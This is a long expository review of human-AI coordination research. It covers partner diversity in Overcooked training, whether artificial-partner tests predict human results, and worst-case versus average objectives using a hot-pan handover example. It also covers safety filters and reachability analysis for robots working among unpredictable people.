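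Comparisons between methods give less support to the idea that more variety is better. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* measured how differently the partners within each of four pools acted in the same situation. Cross-Environment Co-Play had the least varied pool, at 0.299, but produced the best agent. The most varied pool, at 0.429, came from the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), which trains each new partner to score badly with those already in the pool. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the Co-Play agent also practised in many kitchens and learned to predict what would happen next.

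The results are probably mixed because many differences between partners don't change what the agent should do. For example, it can use the same direct handover for ten people who take a pan with slightly different movements but all hold it firmly. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) found that pools with such superficial differences did not produce robust agents. It instead looks for partners who each require a different response. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) goes further, aiming for a pool that covers every best response the agent might need. By this standard, adding one partner with a weak grip improves the pool more than adding many more experts.

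Training for variety can also produce partners unlike any real person. A partner rewarded for failing with others may learn to sabotage the task whenever it is paired with an unfamiliar partner, and an agent gains little from practising with it. *Diversity Is Not All You Need* reports that partners trained to score badly with one another were varied and specialised, but so closely fitted to their own training that they were less useful for training other agents.

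Text descriptions raise a similar problem. When a language model wrote each behaviour without seeing the others, the behaviours were much alike but scored 14.45 out of 15 for quality, which included realism. PopGen's behaviours were 63% more varied but scored 12.74.

Blocking more states doesn't always help either. In most of the kitchens that Kang and colleagues tried, their agent did best when each partner had only one blocked state. In Coordination Ring, it did best with two.

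Filtering out strange partners is risky when the agent will serve people with impairments. Teiletche and colleagues ask a language model whether a real player could plausibly play a given way. A model trained mostly on text about healthy players might reject a cook who puts down every plate after two steps, though someone with a painful wrist might work that way. Designers would do better to ask people with impairments how they work than to rely on the model's judgment of what is realistic.

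### Do tests with artificial partners predict results with people?

Strouse and colleagues tested agents with unfamiliar artificial partners as a "cheap proxy" for testing them with people, and used the results to choose which agents people would play with. This saves time and money, but it works only if agents that do well with artificial partners also do well with people.

The agent that does best with simulated partners sometimes also does best with people. The Cross-Environment Co-Play agent and Kang and colleagues' agent each came first in their own study with other agents, with a human proxy and with people. Ahmad and colleagues tested only two agents with people, but the one that did better with the human proxy in each of five kitchens also did better with people in all five. In each of these studies, though, the winner was the researchers' own method, and agreement about the winner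 doesn't show that the rest of the ranking would hold with people.

The CooT experiments include a more demanding comparison, because Wang and colleagues reported four agents' scores in Coordination Ring with both simulated partners and real people. One of CooT's rivals trained with partners who had hidden preferences, another with a deliberately unpredictable pool of partners, and a third imitated agents that suited their partners well.

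| Agent | Score with artificial partners | Score with people | Collaboration rating | Players who chose it as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 | 4.0 | 18 |
| Unpredictable pool | 40.3 | 53.0 | 3.4 | 8 |
| Hidden preferences | 41.1 | 40.5 | 2.7 | 5 |
| Imitation | 26.2 | 51.0 | 2.0 | 5 |

With artificial partners, the top three agents were too close to separate, and the imitation agent came last by a wide margin. With people, the agent trained on hidden preferences fell from first to last, behind the imitation agent. A designer choosing between those two based on results with artificial partners would probably have picked the wrong one. The reversal needs repeating because the test covered only one kitchen and 36 people, who played eight games with each agent while the artificial partners played 50.

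Human proxies also have limits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared the paths that proxies and people took through three Overcooked kitchens and found that the proxies did not cover everything people did. A proxy may be trained on very little data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games in each kitchen and used half of that data for the proxy. A proxy trained on so few players is unlikely to reflect unusual players, so an agent can do well with it and still fail with the people who most need help.

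Simmons and colleagues have designed a study in which 100 people will play the landing game alone and with each of the four kinds of agent, to check whether the ranking matches the one from artificial partners. They have not yet run it, so there is no evidence that training with limited partners helps an agent work with people.

### What live players scored and how they felt

The table covers the methods described above. Scores and ratings are separate because they can disagree.

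| Method | Live players | Team score with people | Players' own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 114 | Higher than three rivals | Preferred to all three |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | 73 | Highest of six agents, in two kitchens | More adaptive, less frustrating and less in the way |
| Blocked states | 40 | Highest in all five kitchens, with the fewest collisions per delivery | Smoothest to work with |
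| CooT | 36 | Highest of four agents, in one kitchen | Half the players chose it as best |
| Switching patterns of action | 24 | Higher than its one rival in all five kitchens | None reported |
| PopGen | None | – | – |
| Limited partners | None as teammates; 20 played alone | – | – |

The fifth row includes only the 24 of 30 recruited players who completed both sessions. In *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the same three researchers tested a related method with simulated partners and human proxies instead of live players.

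In the CooT study, people scored about ten points more with the imitating agent than with the one trained on hidden preferences, but they rated the imitating agent lower for collaboration. An agent can therefore help a team score higher while being less pleasant to work with, perhaps because the person does most of the adapting. Adapting that much may be tolerable for a few minutes of a game but exhausting for someone who needs help with every meal.

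CooT's lead also depends on the measure. Its score was well above the next best, but its adaptability rating was 3.1, only slightly higher than the 2.9 for the agent trained with an unpredictable pool of partners. Players had eight games with CooT, about half as many as it needed to finish adapting to artificial partners, so it may not have fully adapted to them.

A single question about preference can't separate these effects. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) recorded the score and also asked players about workload, trust, satisfaction, coordination and how smoothly the team worked. It also limited how often the agents could act, to match human players. Without this limit, an agent might raise the score just by working faster than any person could, which would show little about how well it cooperates.

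None of these studies reports including anyone with an impairment. In the Co-Play study, for example, participants had to be able to use an online game. People who couldn't see the screen or work the controls would have dropped out before the first game, so their difficulties would not have lowered any agent's score.

Before recruiting anyone, researchers could start to fill this gap by giving Simmons and colleagues' simulated partners longer delays or making them notice less. If an agent fails with those partners, a designer has good reason not to try it with a person who has similar limits. If it succeeds, it still needs to be tested with such people, because they may have found ways of working that no simulation includes.

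## How much performance with typical partners should be given up to protect against the worst case?

Even when an agent trains with a wide range of partners, its designer must decide how much each partner should count. An agent that maximises its average score will fail a rare partner whenever doing so helps common partners enough to raise the average. The soup robot does this when it hands a hot pan to everyone, even though one person in twenty has a weak grip. To protect that person, the designer has to give the robot a different goal and accept slower service for the other nineteen.

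### Four objectives for one handover

A designer can score a policy in at least four ways:

- Average payoff, which weights each type of partner by how common it is.
- Worst-case utility, which the maximin policy makes as high as possible.
- Worst-case regret, the largest regret with any type, which the minimax-regret policy makes as small as possible.
- Average payoff in the worst few per cent of cases, which is a tail-risk measure. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025) uses the standard name, conditional value at risk, and defines it as the expected loss in the worst fraction α of outcomes.

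| Objective | Direct handover | Setting the pan down | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 6.5 | 4.95 | Direct handover |
| Worst-case utility | −40 | 4 | Setting down |
| Largest regret | 44 | 5 | Setting down |
| Average in the worst 5% of cases | −40 | 4 | Setting down |

Setting the pan down is the maximin choice, meaning that its worst outcome is the least bad, but it lowers the average score by 1.55 points per handover. Once more than about 8% of people have a weak grip, setting the pan down is also better on average, so in a care home it may well be the best choice under all four objectives.

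The tail-risk measure protects people with a weak grip in this example because they make up exactly the worst 5% of cases. If only one person in 1,000 had a weak grip, novices would make up almost all of the worst 5%. Handing the pan over directly would then score 5.08 on this measure and setting it down would score 4.98, so the robot would go back to handing it over. Only worst-case utility and worst-case regret protect people regardless of how rare they are.

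The average includes the scald, as an outcome 44 points worse than setting the pan down. Setting the pan down for everyone loses 3.75 points per handover in time and prevents a scald in 5% of handovers, which comes to 75 points of delay for each scald prevented. A designer who still prefers to set the pan down may think that a scald is worse than its value in the payoff table, in which case they should correct the table and keep maximising the average. Or they may think that time saved for nineteen people can't make up for an injury to the twentieth, in which case no correction to the table is enough and the objective has to change.

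### Buying safety more cheaply

Considering only these two actions overstates how much performance must be given up for protection, because the robot can also test people with a wooden spoon. It could offer two spoons, one after the other, and hand over the pan only if the person takes both without hesitating.

| Policy | Average payoff | Average payoff with a weak grip | Share of all people the robot scalds |
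|---|---|---|---|
| Direct handover | 6.50 | −40.0 | 5% |
| One spoon | 6.81 | −5.8 | 1% |
| Two spoons | 6.00 | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| Setting the pan down | 4.95 | 4.0 | 0% |

One spoon improves on a direct handover in every column, so the designer gives up nothing by using it. A second spoon gives more protection against the worst case but lowers the average by 0.81, so a robot that maximises the average never offers it.

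An earlier section left open whether the robot should accept scalding 1% of people. In a canteen that serves 1,000 people a day, that would mean ten scalds a day, and few employers would keep a waiter who scalded that many. If a scald is scored at about −142 instead of −40, the two-spoon policy starts to have the best average of the four, and at about −563, setting the pan down does. These figures assume that a person's responses to the two spoons are independent, so they don't apply to someone with numb fingers, who may take every spoon smoothly.

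### Regret and deliberate risk

If the robot may choose at random, minimax regret leads to a strange policy in which it hands the pan over directly about 10% of the time and sets it down otherwise. If it hands the pan over with probability p, its expected regret is 5 × (1 − p) with an expert, 1 × (1 − p) with a novice and 44 × p with someone who has a weak grip. The largest of these is minimized when the regrets for the expert and the person with a weak grip are equal, at p = 5/49. The largest regret is then 4.49, compared with 5 if the robot always sets the pan down.

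So the robot would reduce an expert's average loss by half a point but scald one in ten people with a weak grip. Someone with a weak grip who ate there ten times would have a 66% chance of being scalded at least once. A larger penalty for scalding reduces the risk but never removes it. With a payoff of −400, the robot would still hand over the pan 1.2% of the time.

This is a reasonable way to divide up losses of the same kind. If a robot must sometimes delay an expert and sometimes delay a novice, keeping the larger delay small is fair to both. It is not acceptable when one loss is a few seconds and the other is a burn. For injuries, a designer should rule the dangerous action out before comparing regrets. (A later section covers hard limits on how a robot moves.)

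### Training against the worst mix of partners

An agent that could face thousands of situations can't compare its options in a table, so it has to learn a cautious policy through practice. Villin and colleagues do this with a minimax-Bayes method. It builds on *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023), which applied the same idea to unknown environments instead of unknown partners.

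The designer has a pool of training partners but doesn't know how common each kind will be in use. Usual practice gives them all equal frequency. The minimax-Bayes method treats the frequencies as the move of an imaginary adversary, who wants the agent to score badly. If U(π, p) is the agent's score with partner p under policy π, and β(p) is the frequency of that partner, the agent looks for the policy that achieves

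max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>β</sub> Σ<sub>p</sub> β(p) × U(π, p)

With a finite pool of partners, this game has a value, so the result is the same whether the agent or the adversary commits first. A policy that sometimes acts at random is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic policies. The expected score is therefore a sum of fixed scores, each multiplied by the probability of one policy and the frequency of one partner, and the minimax theorem applies to sums of this form.

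In the regret version of the handover, for example, a robot that commits first can guarantee a regret of 4.49 at best, by handing over the pan 10% of the time. If the adversary commits first, it makes 90% of the partners experts and gives the other 10% a weak grip. Both of the robot's actions then have an expected regret of 4.49, so the robot can't do better than that. A robot that hands over the pan 10% of the time will therefore have an average regret of at most 4.49, whatever the real mix of people.

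The example also shows that training a best response to the worst mix isn't enough, because the agent needs a policy that limits regret under every mix. Always handing over the pan is as good as any other policy against the 90–10 mix, but its regret is 44 when the partner has a weak grip.

Training for worst-case utility fails if the pool contains a partner nobody can help. Suppose one partner knocks every pan to the floor, for a payoff of −50 whatever the robot does. The adversary will choose only this partner. Every policy then has the same worst-case utility, so training does not teach the robot to protect people with a weak grip. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore prefer regret, which is zero for every policy with such a partner, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one.

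Using regret takes more computing because the designer has to know the best achievable score with every partner, which usually means training a separate agent for each. Villin and colleagues point out that the utility version also works if the designer keeps hopeless partners out of the pool.

The training method, gradient descent-ascent, adjusts both sides a little at a time:

1. Start with equal frequencies for all partners.
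2. Estimate the agent's score, or its regret, with each partner.
3. Make the partners with low scores, or high regret, more frequent.
4. Change the agent's policy slightly to raise its average score with the current mix.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end pick the policy from a random point in training.

In their cooking experiment, Villin and colleagues also drew a partner at random 5% of the time to keep the program's estimates for the easier partners up to date.

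**Partners outside the pool.** The method comes with a guarantee for people who behave much like some training partner. Suppose that in every situation, the action probabilities of each real partner differ from those of some training partner by less than ε in total. The real worst-case utility is then at most

ε × T² × r ÷ 2

below the worst case in training, where T is the number of steps in the task and r is the largest reward in one step. For regret, the margin is twice as large. There is no similar guarantee for the average, since all the real partners might resemble the most difficult one in the pool.

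This margin is too wide to be very useful. In Villin and colleagues' smaller experiment, which lasted only three steps, the margin is 11.25 points, but the worst-case score in training was 3 and no score could fall below 0. The margin also grows with the square of the task's length. The distance between two partners depends only on the situation where they differ most, so a person who drops full pans is far from a training partner who never does, even if they otherwise act identically.

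### Why caution cost something in one game and not in another

Villin and colleagues compared these methods in two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Games lasted three rounds, and the training pool had nine hand-written partners, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that copies the agent's last move.

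The other game was a version of Overcooked in two kitchens, where each player sees only part of the room and each soup earns 20 points. The table gives results with the ten training partners, which had learned with different attitudes to risk and to sharing rewards.

| Training | Dilemma: average | Dilemma: worst case | Dilemma: largest regret | Cooking: average | Cooking: worst case | Cooking: largest regret |
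|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal frequencies | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 209.7 | 96.8 | 357.6 |
| Maximin utility | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 266.9 | 225.3 | 266.0 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 232.0 | 144.3 | 230.7 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 124.8 | 15.7 | 460.8 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the maximin agent gave up 0.85 points on average, about 10%, to raise its worst score by 1 point. The worst partner always defects, and an agent can score at most 3 points with it, by defecting in all three rounds. The adversary therefore paired the agent almost exclusively with this partner, and the agent never learned how to respond to cooperation. The agent's largest regret, 9, equals the difference in score between three rounds of mutual cooperation and three of mutual defection.

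That sacrifice was larger than it had to be. An agent can defect for as long as its partner defects and still cooperate with partners who cooperate. Villin and colleagues note that a policy with the same worst case and better results elsewhere seems possible. Maximin alone doesn't distinguish between policies with equally good worst cases, so a designer should choose among them by average performance.

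In the cooking game, the maximin agent won on both measures, with no apparent loss in average performance from protecting the worst-off partner. The agent trained with equal frequencies must have fallen well short of the true best response to those frequencies, because no policy can beat that best response on average over the same partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers could calculate everything exactly, so each method reached its own optimum and the trade-off between average and worst-case performance appeared.

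Villin and colleagues hypothesize that the adversary helped in the cooking game, as it probably did, by repeatedly giving the agent practice where its scores were lowest. In one kitchen, the agent that trained with each partner equally often made almost no progress with at least one of them. They suspect that minimax regret came second because their estimates of the best achievable scores were too rough.

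The games also differ in whether learning to handle the hardest partner helps with other partners. Learning to keep out of a clumsy cook's way is useful with other cooks too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting is the best response to a partner who always defects, but it loses points with partners who would have kept cooperating if the agent had cooperated. The handover is similar, because the right action for someone with a weak grip is wrong for an expert. In such cases, the agent has to trade performance with typical partners against protection from the worst case until it can tell the partners apart.

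The maximin agent still scored higher on average with new partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it averaged 8.34 with 512 slightly altered partners, compared with 8.07 for the agent trained with each partner equally often. In the cooking game, the averages were 195.7 and 151.4. However, the maximin agent's worst-case score in cooking fell from 225.3 with training partners to 66.0 with new ones. All of the partners were programs, and ten training policies are a small sample of the ways to cook. A person with an impairment could easily lower the worst case further.

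### Between the average and the worst case

A designer who trusts the prior a little, but not completely, has several options between these extremes.

The robot can use a plausible range for its prior, the share of people with a weak grip, and prepare for the worst value in that range. If the range is 2% to 10%, the worst case is 10%. At that share, handing the pan over directly averages 4.05 and setting it down averages 4.9, so the robot sets it down. If the range ends at 8%, the robot hands the pan over. Only the upper end of the range affects the decision, so the designer needs to research that number.

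Some versions of this idea leave out the rarest types. In *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, Aggarwal and How (2026) studied teams that search for a flag whose location only their opponents know. Their method limits regret over a set of likely types, however the frequencies within that set shift, but assumes that types rare in the prior stay rare. This makes the policy less cautious in the flag search. In the kitchen, though, a set that covers the most likely 95% of people contains only experts and novices, so the robot would hand over every pan and record no regret. A designer who uses this method should choose which types to include by how badly they could be hurt as well as by how common they are.

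Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, use a softer limit. Their imaginary adversary can change a partner's behaviour as much as it likes, but pays a fee that grows with the size of the change. The agent maximises

min<sub>q</sub> [average score if the partner follows q + D(q, p) ÷ τ]

Here p is the partner's actual behaviour, q is the adversary's version and D measures how far apart they are. When τ is near zero, the penalty for changing the partner's behaviour is too large for the adversary to do so, and the agent maximises its ordinary average. When τ is very large, there is almost no penalty, and the agent prepares for the worst case. If the adversary instead changes the mix of partner types in the handover example, a τ of 0.02 is enough to make the robot set the pan down. The adversary then raises the share of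 people with a weak grip from 5% to about 12%.

**Epsilon-safe policies.** A policy is ε-safe if its worst-case score is at most ε below the best that any policy can guarantee. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) traces the idea to McCracken and Bowling, who wanted programs to exploit weak opponents without exposing themselves too much.

In the handover, the best guarantee is 4. With an allowance of 3, the robot could hand over pans at random about 7% of the time, which would raise its overall average by only 0.1. The two-spoon policy also fits within the allowance, since its average score with a weak grip is 2.96 below the guarantee. It would raise the overall average from 4.95 to 6.00, a gain about ten times as large, because it lets the robot find out about the person.

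*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that starts by playing safe and adjusts how much it risks during the interaction. Whenever it earns more than safe play would guarantee, it adds the surplus to a fund, called risk capital, and it can later risk up to that much on cooperating. If the partner takes advantage, the fund shrinks and the agent becomes cautious again.

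Roman and colleagues proved that some trade-off between safety and cooperation is unavoidable but becomes small in a long interaction. They tested their method in a Stag Hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together, but a player who tries it alone gets nothing. Over 100 rounds, perfect cooperation earns 100 points and safe play earns 25.

| Agent | Score with a copy of itself | Score with a partner who never cooperates |
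|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agent | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Risk capital, starting from zero | 27.0 | 24.9 |
| Risk capital, starting with a full fund | 73.4 | 24.6 |

When the agent started with a full fund, it lost a quarter of a point with the hostile partner and gained 46 points with its own copy. When both agents started from zero, neither trusted the other enough to begin. The gain was smaller in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the score rose from 34.1 to 45.4 out of a possible 75.

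This accounting is wrong for injuries. An expert who takes a pan directly earns the robot 6 points more than its guarantee of 4, so after eight pans the fund would cover the 44 points lost in a scald. But eight quick handovers don't compensate anyone for a burn, least of all if a different person suffers it. The robot should take more risk after past successes only to the extent that they show this person can hold a pan.

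### What holds only in zero-sum games

Much of the theory of safe play comes from poker and other two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Ganzfried notes in *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) that the usual definition of ε-safe strategies covers only such games. Roman and colleagues apply the same inequality to games in which both players can gain. It still sets a lower bound on the agent's score, but two useful properties of zero-sum games no longer hold.

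In a two-player zero-sum game, a maximin strategy is also a Nash equilibrium, so an agent that plays it gives up nothing against a competent opponent. In other games, a maximin agent guards against a partner who would hurt themselves to hurt it, and so does worse with every ordinary partner. The algorithms that Jeary and Turrini describe treat an opponent's mistakes as gifts that let the agent take risks later. But when a robot helps a cook make a meal, the cook's mistakes don't benefit the robot, because the two share a goal.

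Ganzfried's alternative works in any game with a finite number of options. It assumes that the other player tries to do harm with a probability the designer chooses, and otherwise acts in their own interest. In one example, two drivers head for a single-lane bridge. If both swerve, each scores 0. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 and the other gains 1. If neither swerves, they crash and lose 10 each. The equilibrium strategy of swerving 90% of the time remains good while the chance of a harmful driver is at most 10%. Above that, the driver should always swerve. Ganzfried adds that a seemingly irrational player may understand the game differently, as a confused pedestrian might.

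Villin and colleagues' result does not have this restriction, because the task can be fully cooperative even though the agent's contest with its imaginary adversary is zero-sum.

Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) show in *Best of Both Worlds* that a player in a symmetric zero-sum game can risk only a fixed total loss, however long the game, and still profit fully from a weak opponent. Their learning method, which applies far more widely, guarantees that the player never falls more than a fixed amount behind a chosen safe strategy.

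If a player, like the soup robot, sees only the result of the action it took, the safe strategy must use every action some of the time, so "always set the pan down" doesn't qualify. An earlier theorem that Müller and colleagues cite shows that no method can stay within a fixed loss of a single safe action and also reliably learn when another action would be better. The robot can find out whether direct handovers work only by trying some, and each trial carries a risk.

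### When caution spoils cooperation

Caution can also change what the partner does. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) study this in *The Price of Paranoia*, using a Stag Hunt where hunting together earns each player 5, playing safe earns 2, and hunting alone loses 5. An agent that maximises its average payoff should hunt if it thinks the other player is at least 70% likely to hunt. They prove that, under a standard approximation, an agent that uses a tail-risk measure needs more confidence before it hunts. For example, an agent that considers only the worst half of outcomes would need 85%. Two such agents may both play safe even though both would prefer to hunt together.

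Qu and colleagues found the opposite. In their version of Overcooked, both agents share the reward for putting onions in a pot, but each is penalized for its own movements. In all 30 runs of ordinary training, one agent learned to do the work and the other learned to stand still. When two agents from different runs had both learned to stand still, they got very little done together. Training with the penalized adversary led both agents to work, and they scored higher with both familiar and new partners.

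The results differ because the two games reward effort differently. In the kitchen, one player's work can replace the other's, so an agent whose partner might stop has a reason to do more itself. In the Stag Hunt, effort is wasted unless both players contribute, so the same risk is a reason to do less. A robot with a partner who may be unreliable should therefore wash more of the dishes, but it should not start lifting a heavy table in the hope that the other person will help.

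Qu and colleagues prove their results only for a few simple kinds of shared task. In a game of tag, where two agents chase a third, their method slightly lowered performance with familiar partners and greatly improved it with new ones. When pairs of small language models debated maths problems, the method raised the share of problems that both models got right by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points, depending on the pair.

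### Who bears the cost

The average doesn't show who gains and who loses. If the robot hands pans directly to 1,000 people instead of setting them down, it gains 3,750 points across 950 experts and novices and loses 2,200 points, all from the 50 people with a weak grip. The robot's average rises, but nobody asked those 50 people whether they would accept a burn so that others could be served sooner.

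If the rare partner is a disabled person, the robot may be part of the reason such partners are rare, because people who get burnt stop coming. Once everyone with a weak grip has left, direct handovers average 8.9 instead of 6.5, so the robot's measured performance improves. A designer who updates the prior from recent users will then see even less reason for caution. The prior should therefore be based on the people who might want to use the robot, including those it has driven away.

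Regret compares the agent with the best that its available actions could achieve, so it doesn't show when a person needs an action the agent lacks. Suppose a robot can either leave a pan on the counter or hand it to someone whose hands shake too much to lift or take it. Both actions fail equally, so the regret is zero and this person has no influence on minimax training. Yet a lidded flask or a robot that pours might serve them well. Before removing a partner from the pool because no available action helps them, a designer should check whether a new action would.

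It also matters whose payoff the score measures. In Villin and colleagues' cooking game, each soup earns both players the same points, so you can't tell from the score which of them had to wait for the other. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) proposes "altruistic regret", which measures how far the partner's payoff falls short of what a good joint outcome would have given them. On this measure, a robot finishing its own work sooner doesn't make up for a person's pain.

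The case for caution is also stronger when the people it slows down can easily opt out. If the robot hands pans over by default, a person with a weak grip has to disclose it or take the risk. If the robot sets pans down instead, an expert in a hurry can just say "I'll take it", which takes a moment and reveals nothing private. Someone with a weak grip might say the same out of embarrassment, so it may still be worth having the robot offer a spoon first.

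How much performance to give up depends on what the rare partner could lose. If the partner could lose only time, average performance is a reasonable guide, perhaps with a limit on how long anyone has to wait. If the partner could be injured, the designer should first look for tests and safer ways of doing the job, since these often reduce performance little or not at all, and then give up whatever speed is still needed to keep the risk to the most vulnerable partner acceptably low.

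### Reporting scores by group

A single average can't show whether a designer has made this tradeoff well. The one-spoon policy has the best average score in the table, 6.81, but it averages −5.8 with people who have a weak grip. If a report gave both scores and the share of people injured in each group, a care home and a restaurant could reach different conclusions from the same test.

Ordinary recruitment won't produce these numbers. If 5% of people have a weak grip, a trial with 24 randomly chosen participants has a 29% chance of including none of them. Even if five such people each receive one pan, the one-spoon robot has a 33% chance of scalding nobody. Researchers therefore have to recruit more people from the groups most at risk than their share of the population, and can then weight the results by real frequencies to get the overall average. Early trials should use cold water instead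 of soup.

Researchers should group people by what they can and can't do in the task. A score for "disabled users" might combine blind cooks, who may have no trouble with a pan once they hold it, with people who can't grip one, and the first group's good results would hide the second group's injuries. Even within a narrow group, researchers should report the worst individual results as well as the average. Scores for small groups also need a margin of error, because good results from three people are weak evidence that a fourth will be safe.

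## How can an agent avoid injuring people whose movements it cannot predict?

Some people's movements are hard to predict however long an agent has watched them. A child may run back for a dropped toy, and someone with poor balance may lurch sideways. An agent that moves among such people needs limits on its own movement that protect them even when its prediction is wrong.

### Separating the planner from the safety layer

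Engineers often divide control of an agent between two programs. A performance planner looks for the fastest or most useful action, and a safety layer, or safety filter, checks that action before the agent carries it out. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) uses a switching rule: the agent takes the planner's action if it would still be safe afterward, and otherwise takes a fallback action, such as braking.

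The designer can then use a planner that nobody can fully check, such as a large neural network, provided the safety layer is reliable. Injuries are also no longer just one term in the planner's score, so a robot can't offset a scald with eight quick handovers.

*CoCoNav* (2026) applies this idea to robots in crowds. A planner proposes a route meant to avoid no-go regions around pedestrians. A separate check either accepts the route or replaces it with one from a certified fallback policy. The robot makes only the first movement of the chosen route, then repeats the process.

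### Reachability analysis

A safety layer has to know whether the robot could still avoid a collision from a given situation. Reachability analysis works this out backwards, starting from the collisions:

1. Mark every state in which the robot and a person collide.
2. For each unmarked state, go through the robot's possible actions. If every one of them could lead to a marked state, given some movement by the person, mark this state too.
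3. Repeat step 2 until there are no new states to mark.

From any marked state, some human movement could force a collision. The robot can stay out of those states forever if it starts outside them and the person moves within the assumed limits. In symbols, each state x has a safety value

V(x) = min{ g(x), max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>h</sub> V(f(x, a, h)) }

Here g(x) is the current safety margin, which is negative in a collision, and f(x, a, h) is the state that follows if the robot does a and the person does h. V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot always makes its best move and the person always makes the most dangerous one. This applies the maximin rule at every step. A state is safe if V(x) is zero or more.

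Suppose a kitchen robot must never touch anyone while it is moving. It travels at 1 m/s, takes half a second to react and slows down by 1 m/s each second. It therefore needs 1.5 seconds and 1 metre to stop. A person who can move at 2 m/s covers 3 metres in that time, so the robot must start braking whenever someone is within 4 metres. At 0.25 m/s, it can let people come within about 1.7 metres. (These numbers are invented. For hot soup the rule would have to be stricter, because soup can also scald someone who walks into a stationary robot.)

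A robot can correct its course earlier by looking ahead than by following a distance rule. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) compared the two methods on a robot arm with a fixed obstacle. The reachability filter, which looks ahead, began to correct the arm's path 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before the closest approach, while the distance rule began only about 0.1 seconds before. The arm avoided the obstacle under both methods, but it braked harder under the distance rule.

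Exact calculation becomes impractical when a state contains more than about seven numbers, according to Hu, who describes a scene with one car and one pedestrian that needs 18. For states that large, designers train a neural network to estimate V, which removes the guarantee.

A robot can also save time by calculating only how far another vehicle could move towards it, as Das and Ornik (2026) propose in *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty*. This takes 0.15 seconds instead of 0.46, and in the directions they report, the result falls at most 4.8% short of the full calculation. But their forecast covers only the next 1.65 seconds and assumes that the other vehicle's acceleration stays within about 0.5 m/s² of its current estimated value, which is false if the driver brakes suddenly.

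Safety filters can also fail in crowds. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a learned filter in simulation, with pedestrians who never moved aside for the robot. The filter succeeded in about 95% of runs with 5 pedestrians, 92% with 10 and 82% with 15. Several people together can block every escape route, even when the robot could avoid each of them alone. Some pedestrians also turned more sharply than the filter's model allowed for. The robot could detect people only within 3.3 metres, a distance that a child running at 3 m/s would cover in just over a second.

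### The freezing robot problem

A robot that allows for every movement people could make may never move. In the kitchen example, it needs 1.7 metres of clear floor around it even to move slowly, and it will rarely have that at dinner time. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) calls this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complicated enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless evasive movements.

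People get through crowds by making room for one another, but a robot that predicts each person's movements separately leaves this out. The area where it predicts people could be then grows until it covers the whole floor. According to Trautman, better forecasts of each person don't solve this problem.

Trautman's method predicts everyone's path jointly, including the robot's own. It starts with a separate forecast for each person and multiplies the probability of any set of paths by a factor for each pair of people at each moment:

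1 − α × exp(−d ÷ 2h²)

d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they need, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. Paths that nearly collide become improbable, so the most probable outcome is one in which people and robot each give way a little. The robot takes the next step of its own path in that outcome.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested a joint method, which plans for cooperation between the robot and the people around it. Their robot completed 488 runs across 6 metres of a university cafeteria at lunchtime, among 5 to 30 people. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best version of the joint method. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the joint method did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. An operator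 stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout, which may have changed how people behaved.

The method works only if people notice the robot and can step aside. People in the busier crowds barely noticed the original robot, so the researchers made it bulkier and gave it a head and a sun hat. People who are blind or looking at a phone still won't see it. A robot's route can be planned on the assumption that people will cooperate, but its safety layer must still be able to stop it in time if someone doesn't give way.

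### Forecasts that widen when a person defies them

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for adjusting how much a robot relies on its forecast of a person's movements, since always trusting the forecast is dangerous and always allowing for every possible movement is too cautious. The robot predicts the person's path with the Boltzmann rule, but uses the rationality parameter, β, to measure how well its model is working, because someone who departs from the forecast may be acting rationally on information the robot lacks.

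The robot assigns probabilities to about ten values of β and updates them by Bayes' rule after each movement it observes. Between observations, it also moves the probabilities back towards equal, so old evidence gradually counts for less.

Suppose the robot thinks someone is walking to the sink, and considers only two values of β. With the high value, the next step is towards the sink 99% of the time, and the remaining 1% is shared among four other directions. With the low value, all five directions are equally likely. (This example leaves out the forgetting.)

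| What the robot has seen | Probability of the high β | Chance that the next step is in any one of the other directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 10% |
| Three steps towards the sink | 0.99 | 0.4% |
| Then a step to the side | 0.60 | 8% |
| Then another step to the side | 0.02 | 20% |

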